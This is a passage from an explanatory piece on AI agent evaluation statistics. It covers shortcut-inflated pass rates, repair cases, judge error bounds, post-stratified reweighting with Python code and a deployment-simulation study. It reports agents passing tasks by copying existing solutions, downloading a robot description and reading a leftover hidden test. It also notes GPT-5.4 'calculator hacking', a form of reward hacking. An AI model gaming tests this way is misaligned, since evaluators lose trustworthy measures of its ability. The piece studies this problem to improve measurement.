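Fable 5 scores far above Fable 5.1 on observed passes but far below it on earned passes. The usual interval does not show this reversal. With a uniform prior, Fable 5's 52 observed passes give an interval of 0.63 to 0.83, while its 13 earned passes give 0.11 to 0.29. Adding more tasks with the same flaw would narrow the first interval without moving it towards the second.

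The last column isn't a good estimate of ability either, since an agent that copied a solution might have been able to write one itself. An agent's pass rate without the shortcut probably lies between the two columns. These figures also don't estimate scores on the full benchmark, because the team used a selected set of tasks. The set-ups differed in whether agents could reach the version history or the internet, so the improvement in the newest models may not come entirely from better behaviour.

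A proper repair is to remove the shortcut and run the task again. In one of the study's three repair cases, three models completed a task by downloading an existing description of a robot. After the team blocked network access, each model made three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed. Blocking the recorded shortcut isn't always enough. In another case, the patch left a second copy of a hidden test in the system, and one of seven new attempts read it.

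The audit can make mistakes too. Two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts by hand and agreed on the full three-way classification in 31 cases. The automated judges matched them in all 31. With a uniform prior, that gives a 95% upper bound of about 9% on the judges' error rate. This bound applies only to cases clear enough for two people to agree on.

If answers leaked into a model's training data, evaluators may find nothing unusual in the record of an attempt. They can prevent such leaks by keeping the tests secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see.

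### A test mix unlike real use

Suppose a system passes 95% of routine tasks and 60% of hard ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives an average of 77.5%. If 90% of real use is routine, users will see

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915

or 91.5%. The test is too pessimistic here because it contains too many hard tasks, but a test with too many easy ones would be too optimistic. More tasks in the same proportions don't help. NIST's generalized accuracy doesn't solve the problem either, because it concerns questions similar to those in the benchmark.

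If the evaluator knows the mix in real use, the repair is to estimate each type separately and weight the estimates by their shares. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification, and HIP-LLM combines its areas of use in a similar way. Say the system passed 95 of 100 routine tasks and 60 of 100 hard ones. With uniform priors, the calculation is:

```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng()
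routine = rng.beta(96, 6, size=100_000)
hard = rng.beta(61, 41, size=100_000)

even = 0.5 * routine + 0.5 * hard
use = 0.9 * routine + 0.1 * hard
np.percentile(even, [2.5, 97.5])  # about 0.72 to 0.82
np.percentile(use, [2.5, 97.5])   # about 0.86 to 0.94
```

The interval for the even mix doesn't come close to 91.5%. The reweighted one contains it and is also slightly narrower, because the variance of the weighted average is

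w₁² × variance for routine tasks + w₂² × variance for hard tasks

and most of the weight falls on routine tasks, where the results vary less. Reweighting can also make the interval much wider. If only 20 of the 200 tests were routine and the system passed 19 of them, the reweighted interval would be about 0.75 to 0.95, because nine tenths of the estimate would rest on those 20 tests. An evaluator who knows the likely mix in advance should therefore put most of the tests where most of the weight will be.

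The weights may be uncertain too. If the routine share is somewhere between 80% and 95%, the pass rate in use could be anywhere from 88% to 93%, even if we knew the pass rate on each type exactly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) suggests publishing reweighted scores for a few standard kinds of use. Publishing the counts for each type would also let readers apply their own weights.

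Reweighting also assumes that routine tasks in the test are like routine tasks in real use, and it can't help with a type of task the test leaves out. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses a version of the second problem. Its method puts an upper bound on the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen, and the bound stays valid however often a developer checks it. The paper extends the method to tests whose mix of tasks differs from real use, but only if the difference is known.

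Another approach is to draw the tests from real use. *K-Bench* (2026) compares two ways of doing this. RealClawBench rebuilt 281 tasks from real sessions between developers and agents, but it could keep a task only if someone could write an automatic check for it. K-Bench keeps the requests as they arrive and relies on judges to score the results, which brings back the problem of grading errors.

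In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had a new model write the next reply in randomly sampled past ChatGPT conversations. They used the share of bad replies to predict how often each type of misbehaviour would occur after release. For types whose frequency then changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the types of disallowed content in that group, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Overall, the method was not clearly better than assuming every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed.

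Some errors remained even with the right mix of prompts. The team predicted that GPT-5.4 would show "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (gaming the score that a model is trained on), in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.
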